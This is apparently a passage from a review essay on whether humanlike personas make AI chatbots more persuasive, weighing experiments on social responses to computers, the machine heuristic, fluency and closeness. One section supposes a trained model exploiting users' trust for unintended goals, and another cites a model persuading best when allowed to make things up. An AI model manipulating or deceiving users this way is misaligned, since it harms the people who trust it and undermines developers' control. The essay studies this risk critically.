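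Seeing a mind in a language model may not lead people to trust its advice. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a preregistered experiment in which the mental states people attributed to language models and their judgements of the models' intelligence predicted trust in the models' advice differently. An experimenter who asks only whether a chatbot seems "humanlike" could therefore confuse the two impressions. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* reports that humanlike design generally improves people's responses but that too much of it can make them uneasy, so a stronger persona doesn't always help the persuader.

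The premise would fail if people randomly assigned a chatbot with a persona liked it more than people assigned one without, but followed its advice no more often. The experiment would have to be large enough to rule out a difference that matters. Experiments on closeness have begun to test the premise.

### On top of argument

Suppose good arguments for the savings account persuade 10 people in 100 to switch, and Rosa's recommendation without arguments persuades 4 in 100. If Rosa gives the same arguments and 14 people switch, the two effects add up. If 12 switch, the effects overlap, but the persona still contributes. If only 10 switch, the premise is false, because the persona has persuaded only people whom the arguments would have persuaded anyway.

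The total could also exceed 14. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that people may be more receptive to rational arguments from someone they trust, in which case a persona would make each argument more persuasive. Or the total could fall below ten, because a persona that is believable as a friend wouldn't usually send 300 words of statistics at a time. In the contest with expert debaters, the AI seemed more humanlike but persuaded people less when it was restricted to a human length and pace.

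El-Sayed and colleagues leave how mechanisms combine to future work. Others who make the argument tend to assume the answer. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, assert that AI is becoming more persuasive as it becomes more humanlike, but don't test this. Peter and colleagues offer more evidence, but their category of "anthropomorphic agents" combines persuasive writing with empathy and role-play, so it can't show what a persona adds to the writing. They also cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which its Claude 3 model persuaded people best when allowed to make things up. That result is about what the model said, so supporters of the view that the message does the persuading could cite it just as well.

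The experiment by Ballot and colleagues comes closer to testing this view, because the chatbot argued its case under both labels and appeared to do better when labeled human. But this result is about claiming to be human, so it doesn't show whether Rosa would have more influence than a plain chatbot with the same arguments.

### One persona, many users

An AI confidant shared by millions of people can push them all in the same direction, whereas a con artist can befriend only so many people, and someone with several human friends will often get conflicting advice. At that scale, even a small effect could matter. If an operator gave 100 million users the same advice and a persona raised the share who followed it by one percentage point, a million more people would follow it. The relationship is also lopsided because, as *Tool or Companion?* points out, the user confides in a system that is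 neither vulnerable nor accountable in return.

The best evidence that a company can exert this kind of control is an episode that Akbulut and colleagues cite for another reason. Replika's developers introduced safety measures that made its companions colder, which altered a great many relationships at once. Users said they felt heartbroken and compared the change to losing a loved one. The episode shows that the company had control over how users felt, but nobody measured whether it could have used that control to change their votes or spending.

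Suleyman gives a reason to doubt that control will stay so concentrated. He expects that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will be able to build a seemingly conscious AI, so such systems will be very widely distributed. If thousands of independent operators ran their own personas, or users wrote their own, no single operator could steer everyone. But Suleyman also says that people could build these systems by accessing the large developers' models. A developer might then retain some control over thousands of personas that appear independent.

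A developer also controls plain chatbots that very many people use. Control therefore multiplies any influence a persona adds, but it isn't evidence that a persona adds any.

### Chosen personas and trained ones

In the misuse version of the argument, an operator chooses a persona for the influence it gives. The operator might be a swindler posing as a sweetheart, or a company that just wants people to keep chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, for example, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025) studied the emotional messages that companion apps send just as users say goodbye.

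One reader of Daily Nous objected that Dennett's own philosophy allows people to treat a machine as though it had a mind when doing so is useful. Another replied that this was the danger, because certain people find it useful for the rest of us to treat counterfeit people as real. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) objects instead that relying too much on cautionary tales gives a false picture of humanlike design, which can also benefit users. This is a fair point about harm, but it hardly weakens the case that a persona adds influence, since a persona that helps a chatbot talk someone into exercising might also help it talk them into a bad loan.

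In the misalignment version, training gives the model a warm, attentive character, users come to trust it, and the model uses their trust for goals its developers never intended. Nobody chooses the persona in order to manipulate anyone. This version needs a different premise about control, which is that the same model talks to very many people and its developer may have no control over what it does with their trust.

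Akbulut and colleagues support the first half of this account. They cite an analysis in which a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained statements that would seem humanlike coming from an AI, such as claims to have cried at a film. Models learn from this kind of human writing, and training them to be helpful and harmless may accidentally add humanlike cues. Akbulut and colleagues also argue that an AI can undermine a user's autonomy without anyone intending it. But they don't describe a model that exploits trust for its own aims, so the second half needs separate evidence about models' aims and behavior.

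Suleyman says that seemingly conscious AI "will not arise by accident", but he is describing a system with long memory, apparent desires and the freedom to set its own goals. A model could win people's trust with far less, so his claim does not rule out the misalignment version. He also observes that current models have engaging personalities although nobody explicitly built them to have full personality or empathy, and that a survey of 6,000 regular users found companionship and therapy to be the most common use.

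The two versions also call for different experiments. To test the misuse version, a researcher can compare a persona designed to influence people with a plain chatbot. To test the misalignment version, she would have to remove the warmth from a model's ordinary character, leave its competence intact, and see whether people became less likely to follow its bad advice. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish trust based on a system's abilities from trust based on feelings of closeness. After years of correct answers, people could trust a model's abilities even if its manner were dry, so they might still follow its bad advice. Making such a model less humanlike would do little to limit its influence.

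## The view that fluent conversation already makes a machine a social partner

Both views so far treat the persona as something a designer adds to a chatbot and a researcher could remove. The computers-as-social-actors thesis casts doubt on this. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon, who developed it in the 1990s, held that people apply social rules to a computer if it uses words, responds to what they do and fills a role such as tutor. "The minute you put words on the screen, you've got a social interface," Nass said in 1996. If he was right, a chatbot that explains a tax form in flat, impersonal sentences is already a social partner, and its fluency can't be separated from its persona.

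Boissin and colleagues found that neither the apparent speaker nor the tone mattered much. The natural explanation for such results is that people respond to arguments and ignore the source. The thesis suggests another explanation: if any responsive text makes a machine a social partner, everyone in the experiment already had one, and the persona may have had little to add. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need text that changes minds without seeming to come from a speaker.

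### Politeness towards a computer

People often give kinder feedback to someone's face than to a third party. In 1994 Nass and his colleagues tested whether people treat computers the same way. As Heyselaar (2023) describes in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, a computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on the same machine, and others rated it on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 from students who used the same machine and 4.5 from those who used the other.

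The computer had no face or voice. It called itself "this computer" rather than "I" and never used language that suggested feelings. It had almost no humanlike style, yet the students still seemed to be polite to it, though there were only ten of them in each group.

In a 2000 review of this research, Nass and Moon called such responses mindless, meaning that people follow a familiar social script without considering whether it fits the situation, as someone might answer "you too" when a waiter says "enjoy your meal". For example, people applied gender stereotypes to computers and thought that a television set labeled a specialist provided better content than one labeled a generalist.

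Nass and Moon denied that this was anthropomorphism, which in their sense "involves the thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics" (quoted in Lombard and Xu, 2021, *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*). Participants held no such belief, and they behaved socially even though they explicitly denied that computers deserved it. Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution. For most of human history only living creatures, and mostly humans, behaved socially, so people evolved quick, automatic reactions to social behaviour and had no reason to evolve separate ones for machines. According to Heyselaar, they thought that anthropomorphism took effort and was hard to sustain, whereas accepting what seems real was automatic.

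This distinction matters for the amplification argument, whose second premise is that a persona leads people to credit an AI with feelings, intentions or loyalty. If social responses are mindless, people's politeness or team spirit could work in a chatbot's favor even when they credit it with none of these things. Surveying them about whether it has feelings would then miss the effect, and telling them it is an AI might do little to prevent it.

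### The same text from a teammate

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested persuasion more directly than studies of politeness do, by measuring whether people took a computer's advice. They asked 56 students to rank 12 items, including a flashlight and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then saw a computer's different ranking, exchanged information with the computer about each item, and ranked the items again. The computer's ranking always differed from the student's in the same pattern, and its text was identical for everyone.

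The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. These students moved their rankings significantly closer to the computer's than those who expected to be evaluated on their own work alone. They also rated the computer's information as better and friendlier, although everyone had read the same words. But telling students that they and the computer were on the "blue team" had no detectable effect.

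Nass and colleagues concluded that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with a person. But their experiment had no human teammates, so the comparison relies on earlier studies of people. A less social explanation is also possible, since a student whose evaluation is tied to the computer's has a practical reason to take its information seriously. The researchers deny that the sample was too small to detect an effect of the team name, but with only 28 students on each side of the comparison, they couldn't have ruled out a moderate one.

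Even on the researchers' own reading, the result is a problem for the strongest version of the thesis. The text stayed the same, but its influence changed when the researchers told students something different about their relationship to the machine, so text alone didn't account for the whole social response, though it may have been enough for some of it.

### Thirty years later

Reeves and Nass claimed that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media", whatever their experience. If this response is evolved, the politeness experiment should still work 30 years later. Heyselaar repeated it with 132 participants, using the original scripts and an ordinary desktop computer. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants gave it on the computer they were rating or on another one. By the usual power calculation, a sample of this size could have missed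 a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, but not one close to the size of the original effect.

Her explanation is that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. The students of the early 1990s used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, so a machine that taught them and praised itself was new to them. She also describes research in which people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and rated it less likeable and less intimate each time. If she is right, people may stop responding socially to chatbots within a generation.

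Heyselaar acknowledges that participants may instead have been polite on both computers. People now tend to assume that computers share data, so participants may have thought the first computer would see whatever they typed into the second. Both new averages fit this explanation fairly well, because they are close to the polite rating from 1994 rather than the frank one. But comparing raw scores from different countries and decades is risky. The 1994 researchers also treated more varied ratings as a sign of honesty, and on that measure the new results fell between the old polite and frank groups.

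The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults still do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. It attributes the difference to familiarity. Familiarity can't mean only years of use, since many people in their late forties have used computers for longer than a 25-year-old has been alive. Growing up with responsive machines may matter more, though a comparison of age groups can't separate its influence from other differences between generations. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone responds socially to every computer.

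### From desktop computers to language models

The thesis's failure on desktop computers doesn't settle whether it holds for chatbots, which are far more responsive. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites Heyselaar's result but predicts that the thesis will hold for language models, because they are still an emerging technology and give more advanced social cues. That prediction may stop being true as people get used to them.

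*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers prompted language models to write like someone with or without symptoms of anxiety, or like an extrovert or an introvert. In a third, preregistered experiment, the model mirrored or inverted the participant's own personality. Each experiment had 100 participants, all of whom knew they were dealing with an artificial system. Affiliation was based on shared traits, as it is among people.

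This supports the thesis, since a rule about human friendship also applied to software that nobody mistook for a friend. But the researchers produced the difference by changing how the model wrote, and changing its apparent personality would have had no effect if fluent dialogue had already triggered the whole social response. The experiments also concern affiliation, which may or may not affect what people believe.

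Lombard and Xu's revised thesis allows for such differences. They divide social cues into primary ones, such as a face, a gesture or a human-sounding voice, each of which is enough to evoke a social response, and secondary ones, which are not enough on their own. They class language as secondary because its effect depends so much on the wording. They suggest that a water bottle labelled "drink me" may get more of a social response than one labelled "drink it", and they cite research in which warm, informal language evoked more of a social response than cold or formal language. This contradicts Nass's remark about words on a screen. But they think the ability to respond to a user should be enough by itself, so a chatbot could still qualify as a social partner where a printed leaflet would not.

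Their version is more plausible than the original but harder to refute. They argue that people treat machines differently from humans just as they treat children differently from strangers, so an experiment that finds a difference doesn't count against their view. They even find a subtle social element in using a hammer. If using a hammer can be social, we learn very little about whether anyone will take a chatbot's advice by calling it social. The useful claim about influence is the narrower one that people respond to a conversational machine in ways that change what they believe or do, and would not respond that way to the same content without a conversation.

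### When the machine seems gullible

A social response to a machine does not necessarily make the machine more persuasive. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. The chatbot in those experiments, known as DebunkBot, had instructions to persuade people effectively, in simple language, and to help them reflect on their beliefs, but the instructions gave it no name, character or feelings.

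Some participants nevertheless dismissed it as they might dismiss a naive acquaintance. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another complained that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, in which people attribute unfavourable human qualities, such as gullibility or bias, to a system and reject its responses because of them.

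A third participant was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses" and then told the machine to take a hike. This illustrates Nass's view well, because the participant spoke to the machine as if it were a person even while calling it a pile of wires.

Wardle and colleagues suggest that judgements like these may weaken persuasion however good the arguments are. They did not measure how much influence the chatbot lost, and the transcripts don't show whether participants judged the chatbot before or after rejecting its arguments. Someone who has already decided to reject an argument may then insult the chatbot. Some complaints are also not clearly about a humanlike flaw. The participant who said the chatbot believed whatever it was told also called it "an AI model", and the complaint could reasonably describe software that learned from other people's writing. Researchers could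 test whether seeming gullible reduces influence by randomly varying how gullible a chatbot seems while keeping its evidence the same.

The transcripts also make it harder to say that DebunkBot had no persona. Wardle and colleagues report that it frequently asked open-ended questions, affirmed what people said and reflected it back to them. Counsellors use these techniques in motivational interviewing, but nobody had prompted DebunkBot to use them. Users can form an impression of a chatbot from this kind of manner even if nobody designed it. Wardle and colleagues point out that most persuasion experiments don't measure such impressions beforehand, so researchers may credit the arguments with an effect that partly depended on how people saw the speaker.

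### Text with no speaker

Autocomplete lets researchers study the influence of fluent text without a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest sentence continuations favouring one side. People who used the assistant wrote posts that leaned towards its side, and their opinions in a survey afterwards leaned the same way. Many were unaware that the suggestions favoured one side or had affected them.

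Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about other public issues, such as the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also shifted opinions more than similar arguments read as static text.

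An autocomplete suggestion appears as a possible ending to the user's own sentence. It doesn't greet the user, ask a question or wait for an answer. Some participants may still have thought of the assistant as a collaborator, but it was much less like a social partner than DebunkBot. An AI can therefore change opinions with very little conversation, so the computers-as-social-actors thesis can't explain all AI influence.

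The comparison with static text suggests that the information can't explain all of the effect either. Part of the explanation may be that people try to stay consistent with what they have written. A woman who accepts the suggestion "because it keeps families in touch" has written a sentence in favour of social media, and may be inclined to agree with it when she answers the survey. This kind of influence would work through a person's own words and would need neither a persona nor an especially good argument.

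### Easy to read and well written

Autocomplete might also work because it saves effort, and psychologists have long known that effort affects belief. Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. The ease of reading seems to have felt like a sign of truth, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

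Processing fluency, or how easily a reader takes in a text, differs from writing competence. A lawyer can write a competent contract that almost nobody finds easy to read, and a false statement in large, clear type can be easy to read even if writing it took no skill. Chatbots often produce text that is both competent and easy to read, so an experiment that compares a chatbot's essay with a clumsy one doesn't show which quality made the difference. A researcher could separate the two by changing only the typeface, or by rewriting the text in harder sentences that contain the same information.

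Processing fluency affects how true a sentence seems no matter who readers think wrote it, so if it contributes to AI persuasion, it does so without needing a social partner. It would also slightly qualify the view that persuasion comes from the message, because two messages with the same facts could differ in influence if one was easier to read.

### What a persona can still add

The original thesis was right that a machine doesn't need a designed persona to get a social reaction. A persona may still add something, though, as Nass's own research suggests. In one experiment, two computers gave people the same information, but one was assertive, while the other was hesitant, phrased its points as questions and always went second. People noticed the difference in personality, so style still mattered even though both computers communicated in text.

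Telling people that a machine is human can also change how they behave. In another laboratory experiment, participants exchanged text messages with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who thought a person in the next room was writing the replies did much more to build a relationship than those who knew they came from a program. Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, reports that the AI outperformed humans at establishing closeness only when it was labelled as human.

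The early experiments can't show what a long-term relationship adds, such as the effect of confiding in a chatbot for a year. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, these experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots can adapt to their users and remember them.

Researchers can therefore still test style, claimed humanity and relationships separately, but they can't treat a plain chatbot as a baseline free of social influence. Suppose a plain chatbot moves opinion by 10 points and a warm one by 11. The warmth has added one point, but some of the first 10 may depend on people responding to a conversational partner. To measure that part, researchers would need another group given the same arguments without a conversation, for example in an unsigned leaflet. Even then, they would have to allow for the chatbot being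 able to answer objections, unlike a leaflet.

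## The view that a machine persuades because it is a machine

Two sisters who can't agree on how to divide their late mother's furniture might accept a chatbot's proposal more readily than a cousin's, because the chatbot has no ties to either sister and nothing to gain. If it called itself Rosa and expressed deep sympathy for the younger sister, the older one might well stop listening because it would seem to have taken a side.

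According to the view in this section, people listen to a machine because they know it isn't a person. It seems informed, impartial and free of any agenda, and a friendly persona could spoil that impression and weaken the machine's influence. This is nearly the reverse of the computers-as-social-actors thesis, according to which people respond to a chatbot much as they would to a person.

This view rests on what the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that what a machine produces is probably accurate and unbiased. The best-known evidence for it comes from experiments published in 2019, before today's chatbots. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then offered them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the same advice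 when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people, which the researchers called algorithm appreciation. There is also evidence of the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. People discount an algorithm's output after seeing it make mistakes, as Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Generated Ads*.

If chatbots persuade because they are machines, the same text should be more persuasive when it is labeled as coming from an AI than when it is labeled as coming from a human. Recent experiments have mostly not found this effect. But an AI can have some kinds of authority without anyone assuming that machines are objective.

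### Three kinds of authority

A pharmacist who explains exactly why two drugs are dangerous together shows her expertise through the explanation. Bathroom scales have a different kind of authority, because people assume the reading isn't adjusted to please them. A customs officer's authority comes from his office, so he can make a traveller open a suitcase regardless of how much he knows.

An AI can show expertise through fluent text alone. It can benefit from the supposed objectivity of machines only if people know it is a machine, so it would lose that advantage by claiming to be human. To have the authority of an office, it needs a real mandate from an institution or must impersonate a human who has one. The evidence is strongest for expertise and weakest for the authority of an office.

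### Expertise shown in the text

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested how far people follow advice about everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the generous one. The researchers told 189 British participants that the advice came either from ChatGPT or from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

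People who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than people who read generous advice, whether the advice was labelled as a philosopher's or ChatGPT's. The gap was about 13 points on a 100-point scale under one label and 15 under the other, which was not a significant difference. But the published figures imply an interval of roughly 11 points either side of that two-point difference, so this experiment can't rule out that one label was much more persuasive. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, at 57.6 against 51.1, although the words were the same.

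A second experiment, with 490 participants, is more informative. Each person first answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with other problems. Half got sensible replies, and the rest got useless ones, such as a suggestion to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. AdviceAI then appeared to give its view on the original dilemma, in a passage the researchers had prepared.

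AdviceAI was no less persuasive when its earlier replies had been useless. Between people's first and second answers, the gap between those who got selfish advice and those who got generous advice widened by about 24 points when the earlier replies had been sensible, and by about 29 when they had been absurd. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the interval rules out a loss of more than about five points from the earlier nonsense. One reason may be that the final passage changed people's opinion of the chatbot. They rated the useless version at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50 after its first replies, and at 0.6 after reading its sensible final passage.

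The third experiment complicates the view that people are persuaded by the message, whatever its source. The earlier results seem to favour that view, since people apparently judged the advice and ignored its source. In the third experiment, the researchers gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, with only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or with ridiculous reasons, including that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200.

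The bare recommendation moved answers 6.9 points towards selfishness. Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive, although the averages imply a shift of about ten points, so good reasons may have helped a little. Advice with ridiculous reasons moved answers 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and advise caution about it. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the shift towards selfishness may have come from thinking about the dilemma again.

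They conclude that people deferred to the chatbot case by case. Participants checked the advice and, if nothing looked obviously wrong, moved towards it because the chatbot had recommended it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI persuades by supplying many claims. In the *Just the facts* experiments, the chatbot lost its influence over conspiracy beliefs when it couldn't offer counterevidence. The results may differ because people wanted different things. Someone who has believed for years that NASA faked the moon landings has reasons that need an answer, while someone with no strong opinion about an uncle and a laptop may be content with a recommendation.

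The AI did not need a persona in either case. AdviceAI had a name, but its influence in the third experiment seems to have required little more than a coherent paragraph. This low standard of expertise is part of what worries the researchers, who think people should work through moral questions for themselves.

### Sounding certain

Advice can also seem expert because it sounds confident. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz for money, with two possible answers to each question. A partner tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was right about half the time. The partner was either a human, who earned more by succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The quiz takers knew only that it could be either.

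| | With Claude | With a human |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the answer the partner argued for, overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| When that answer was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When that answer was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of answers right. When Claude argued for wrong answers, this fell to 55.1 percent.

The researchers then looked for features of Claude's messages that might explain its lead. Claude used more "maximizers" than the humans did. These are words such as "completely", "absolutely" and "definitely" that leave no room for doubt, and people were more likely to go along with partners who used them. In a model that also included message length and emotional tone, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead. Hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" didn't predict compliance.

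This is modest evidence that sounding certain makes a message more persuasive. The researchers did not randomly assign how certain the messages sounded, so maximizers may have appeared alongside something else that persuaded people. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive. A better test would send everyone the same message, except that some people would read "definitely" where others read "probably".

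If conviction does help, it helps an AI that people haven't identified as an AI, so the effect isn't a form of the machine heuristic. Conviction may also reduce the AI's influence after it argues for a wrong answer. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because of questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After people saw through such an attempt and stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer, their overall compliance with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. Compliance with human persuaders barely changed, from 60.0 to 59.1 percent.

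That looks like algorithm aversion, but the quiz takers had not been told whether their partner was a human or an AI. They may have guessed, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Or they may have punished overconfidence, which would fit earlier research, cited by Liu and colleagues, on confident speakers who turn out to be wrong. By contrast, people forgave AdviceAI after its advice about potted plants. The quiz takers were losing money to a partner who argued for falsehoods, which probably gave them a stronger reason to stop listening than a silly answer about teamwork would.

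### Authority in advertisements

An AI can also draw on the authority of experts by writing about them. Meguellati and colleagues showed 800 Americans pairs of advertisements for an invented phone, one made by humans and one by AI. Each pair used a single type of appeal, and 200 people saw each pair. The authority advertisements stressed expert endorsements and professional credibility. Participants chose a favourite and explained their choice before they were told that one of the two was AI-generated and guessed which.

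| Appeal | Preferred the AI advertisement | Correctly identified it as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Consensus | 62.5% | 75.5% |
| Rational argument | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| Scarcity | 51.5% | 31.0% |

Overall, 59.1 percent preferred the AI version. Its lead was largest when the advertisement appealed to authority, and one participant said the look of an AI advertisement reminded them of "a professor's lecture room". No professor had endorsed the phone, and the AI didn't pretend to be one, so the appeal to authority worked without giving the writer an identity.

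The experiment is weaker evidence about text than this suggests. The advertisements included pictures, which came from an image generator in the AI versions, and many participants praised the colours and the match between words and image. Each appeal was also tested with only one pair of advertisements, so the gap between authority and scarcity may reflect those particular advertisements. Nor does preferring an advertisement show that a participant would buy the phone.

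The researchers also report a "detection penalty" of 21.2 points. Among people who took the AI advertisement for human work, 71.5 percent preferred it, compared with 50.3 percent of those who correctly identified it. The other 49.7 percent of those who identified it preferred the human advertisement, so the two were about even in that group. The researchers nonetheless conclude that AI advertisements won despite the penalty, because they wrongly compare the 50.3 percent with the 40.9 percent that human advertisements received overall.

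It's also doubtful that detection caused the loss. People chose first and guessed afterwards, so someone who thinks AI work is inferior might have labelled whichever advertisement she liked less as the AI's. Participants recognised the AI most often in the consensus pair, where its advertisement won easily, and least often in the scarcity pair, where it barely won, which isn't the pattern one would expect from a penalty for detection. To find out whether knowing the origin matters, researchers would have to label the advertisements before people choose.

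### The supposed objectivity of machines

None of this evidence depends on people thinking that machines are objective. The machine heuristic predicts that an AI label will give advice an advantage, but people tend to say they prefer human advice on moral and medical questions. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises research by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, who found that people expect artificial advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with the best overall outcome, and trust advisers less for reasoning that way. Everett comments that trust depends not only on accuracy but also on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses. The detachment that makes a machine seem impartial may therefore make people trust it less on moral questions.

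Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde found a similar pattern in medicine (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). They showed people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People who believed that an AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and said they would be less willing to follow it. These are ratings and intentions, and the philosopher in the laptop experiment shows that a better-rated adviser isn't always more persuasive. The human in the comparison was also a doctor, so people may have rated the AI's advice lower more because the AI lacked medical credentials than because it was a machine.

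The most direct contrary evidence comes from Ballot and colleagues, whose chatbot weakened COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs more when it was labeled as human than when it was labeled as AI. They state in their paper's title that chatbots reduce such beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

Their supplementary analysis suggests why. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, and this statistically accounted for 3.9 of the roughly six points of difference in belief between the labels. They also felt less pressure on their freedom to decide from the supposed human, but this didn't clearly explain any of the difference. Neutrality therefore does seem to matter, as the machine heuristic assumes, but it was a mistake to expect people to see the machine as more neutral. Someone who distrusts vaccine makers may well distrust a technology company's chatbot too, and think that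 a communication student has less to gain.

This analysis is limited because the researchers varied the label but not how neutral the speaker seemed. People may have called the speaker neutral because they had found the arguments convincing. The advantage is also less certain on another measure. About 18 percent of the human-label group and 12 percent of the AI-label group met the researchers' criterion for having converted from their belief, but the difference was not significant.

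The experiment was also a hard test for the machine heuristic, because the AI didn't write like a machine. Its replies were rewritten under an instruction to "dial down the overwhelming amount of information", avoid encyclopaedic references and make slight grammatical errors. These changes removed much of what might make a machine seem accurate. The AI label hurt a chatbot that wrote like a hurried human expert, but it might not hurt one that wrote precise, impersonal summaries.

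Boissin and colleagues found no clear effect of tone or label. This supports neither the claim that an AI is more persuasive because it is a machine nor the fear that a friendly manner would remove that advantage.

Better evidence supports the narrower idea that a chatbot loses influence when it seems to have an agenda. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot persuaded less once people knew its purpose and instructions, and the experiment on perceived political bias had a similar result. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, reports research in which chatbots that gave balanced viewpoints could win the trust of people with different ideologies, including strong believers in conspiracy theories.

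In these cases people seem to have judged a chatbot's impartiality from what it said and what they learned about its purpose, rather than simply assuming it was impartial because it was a machine. That leaves less for the machine heuristic to explain, though it might still matter in disputes where any human would have a stake, as with the sisters and their furniture. Researchers could test this by giving people in a real disagreement the same proposal from an impersonal AI, a warm AI with a name, or a human mediator. If the impersonal AI persuaded the most people, and its lead disappeared among those who had been told it was human, the machine heuristic would be the most likely explanation.

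Algorithm appreciation for numerical estimates could also coexist with aversion to AI advice on morals and health. A person's weight has a correct value, which a machine might plausibly estimate better than a stranger could. Whether to disappoint an uncle is a question with no correct value to estimate, and people may feel that only someone with experience of family relationships is qualified to answer it.

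### The authority of an office

Authority that comes from holding an office differs from expertise because it doesn't depend on being right. An employee will usually attend a meeting even if she thinks her manager scheduled it foolishly. She does so partly because the manager can reward or punish her, which makes this influence similar to what Kelman called compliance. A chatbot on someone's phone normally has no such power, and telling a user that it is as intelligent as her manager won't give it any.

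An institution can supply the power, however. A nurse goes to work on Saturday if her employer's scheduling software assigns her that shift. If a tax agency's chatbot tells a shopkeeper that his return is due on Friday, he has reason to act on it because the agency can fine him. Neither system needs a name or a kind manner, as long as people believe it is acting on the institution's behalf. A false claim to represent a tax agency could therefore work as well as a true one until somebody checked.

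An AI has no official authority, but it can imitate a person who does. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the department's cable, the impersonator contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and used the messaging app Signal. The messages would have had no authority if they had openly come from an AI, so the impersonator needed the recipients to believe that Rubio was speaking.

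An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed, so the episode shows only how someone tried to use the authority of an office. A foreign minister who knew Rubio might also have responded to the familiar voice. Controlled experiments on AI have so far provided little evidence about the authority of an office. The philosopher in the laptop dilemma had a doctorate but no power over anyone, and the students, journalists and trainee social workers in the COVID-19 experiment had no power over the participants. Claiming to be human made little difference in some of these experiments, but that is no reason to think that claiming to be a judge, a police officer or someone's boss would make little difference.

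A useful experiment would separate the effect of having authority from the effect of seeming human. In a simulated workplace, participants could receive the same instruction from a human supervisor, an AI that the company had openly put in charge, an AI posing as the human supervisor, or an AI with no role in the company. If participants obeyed the openly appointed AI as readily as the human supervisor, the supervisor's authority would explain their obedience, and an AI impersonating the supervisor would gain more from falsely claiming that authority than from its humanlike persona.

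## Whether liking and closeness change what people believe and do

Employees often follow instructions from a manager they dislike. A friend can't give orders, so her recommendations influence people only because of what she knows and how they feel about her. It is less clear that an AI can gain influence through such feelings. The widower might look forward to Rosa's company every evening but still not move his savings.

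A persona seems to make people fonder of an AI, usually by a modest amount, but there is much less evidence that they then follow its advice.

### Closeness to a supposed human

The Fast Friends procedure is a way to make strangers feel close quickly by having them take turns answering increasingly personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory is. Kleinert adapted it for a 15-minute text exchange with 492 students at German universities. Each student answered a question and then read a partner's answer to it. The researchers had prepared the partners' answers in advance, some with real students and some with Google's PaLM 2, a language model instructed to invent six students and answer as them. Afterwards, participants rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped to different degrees.

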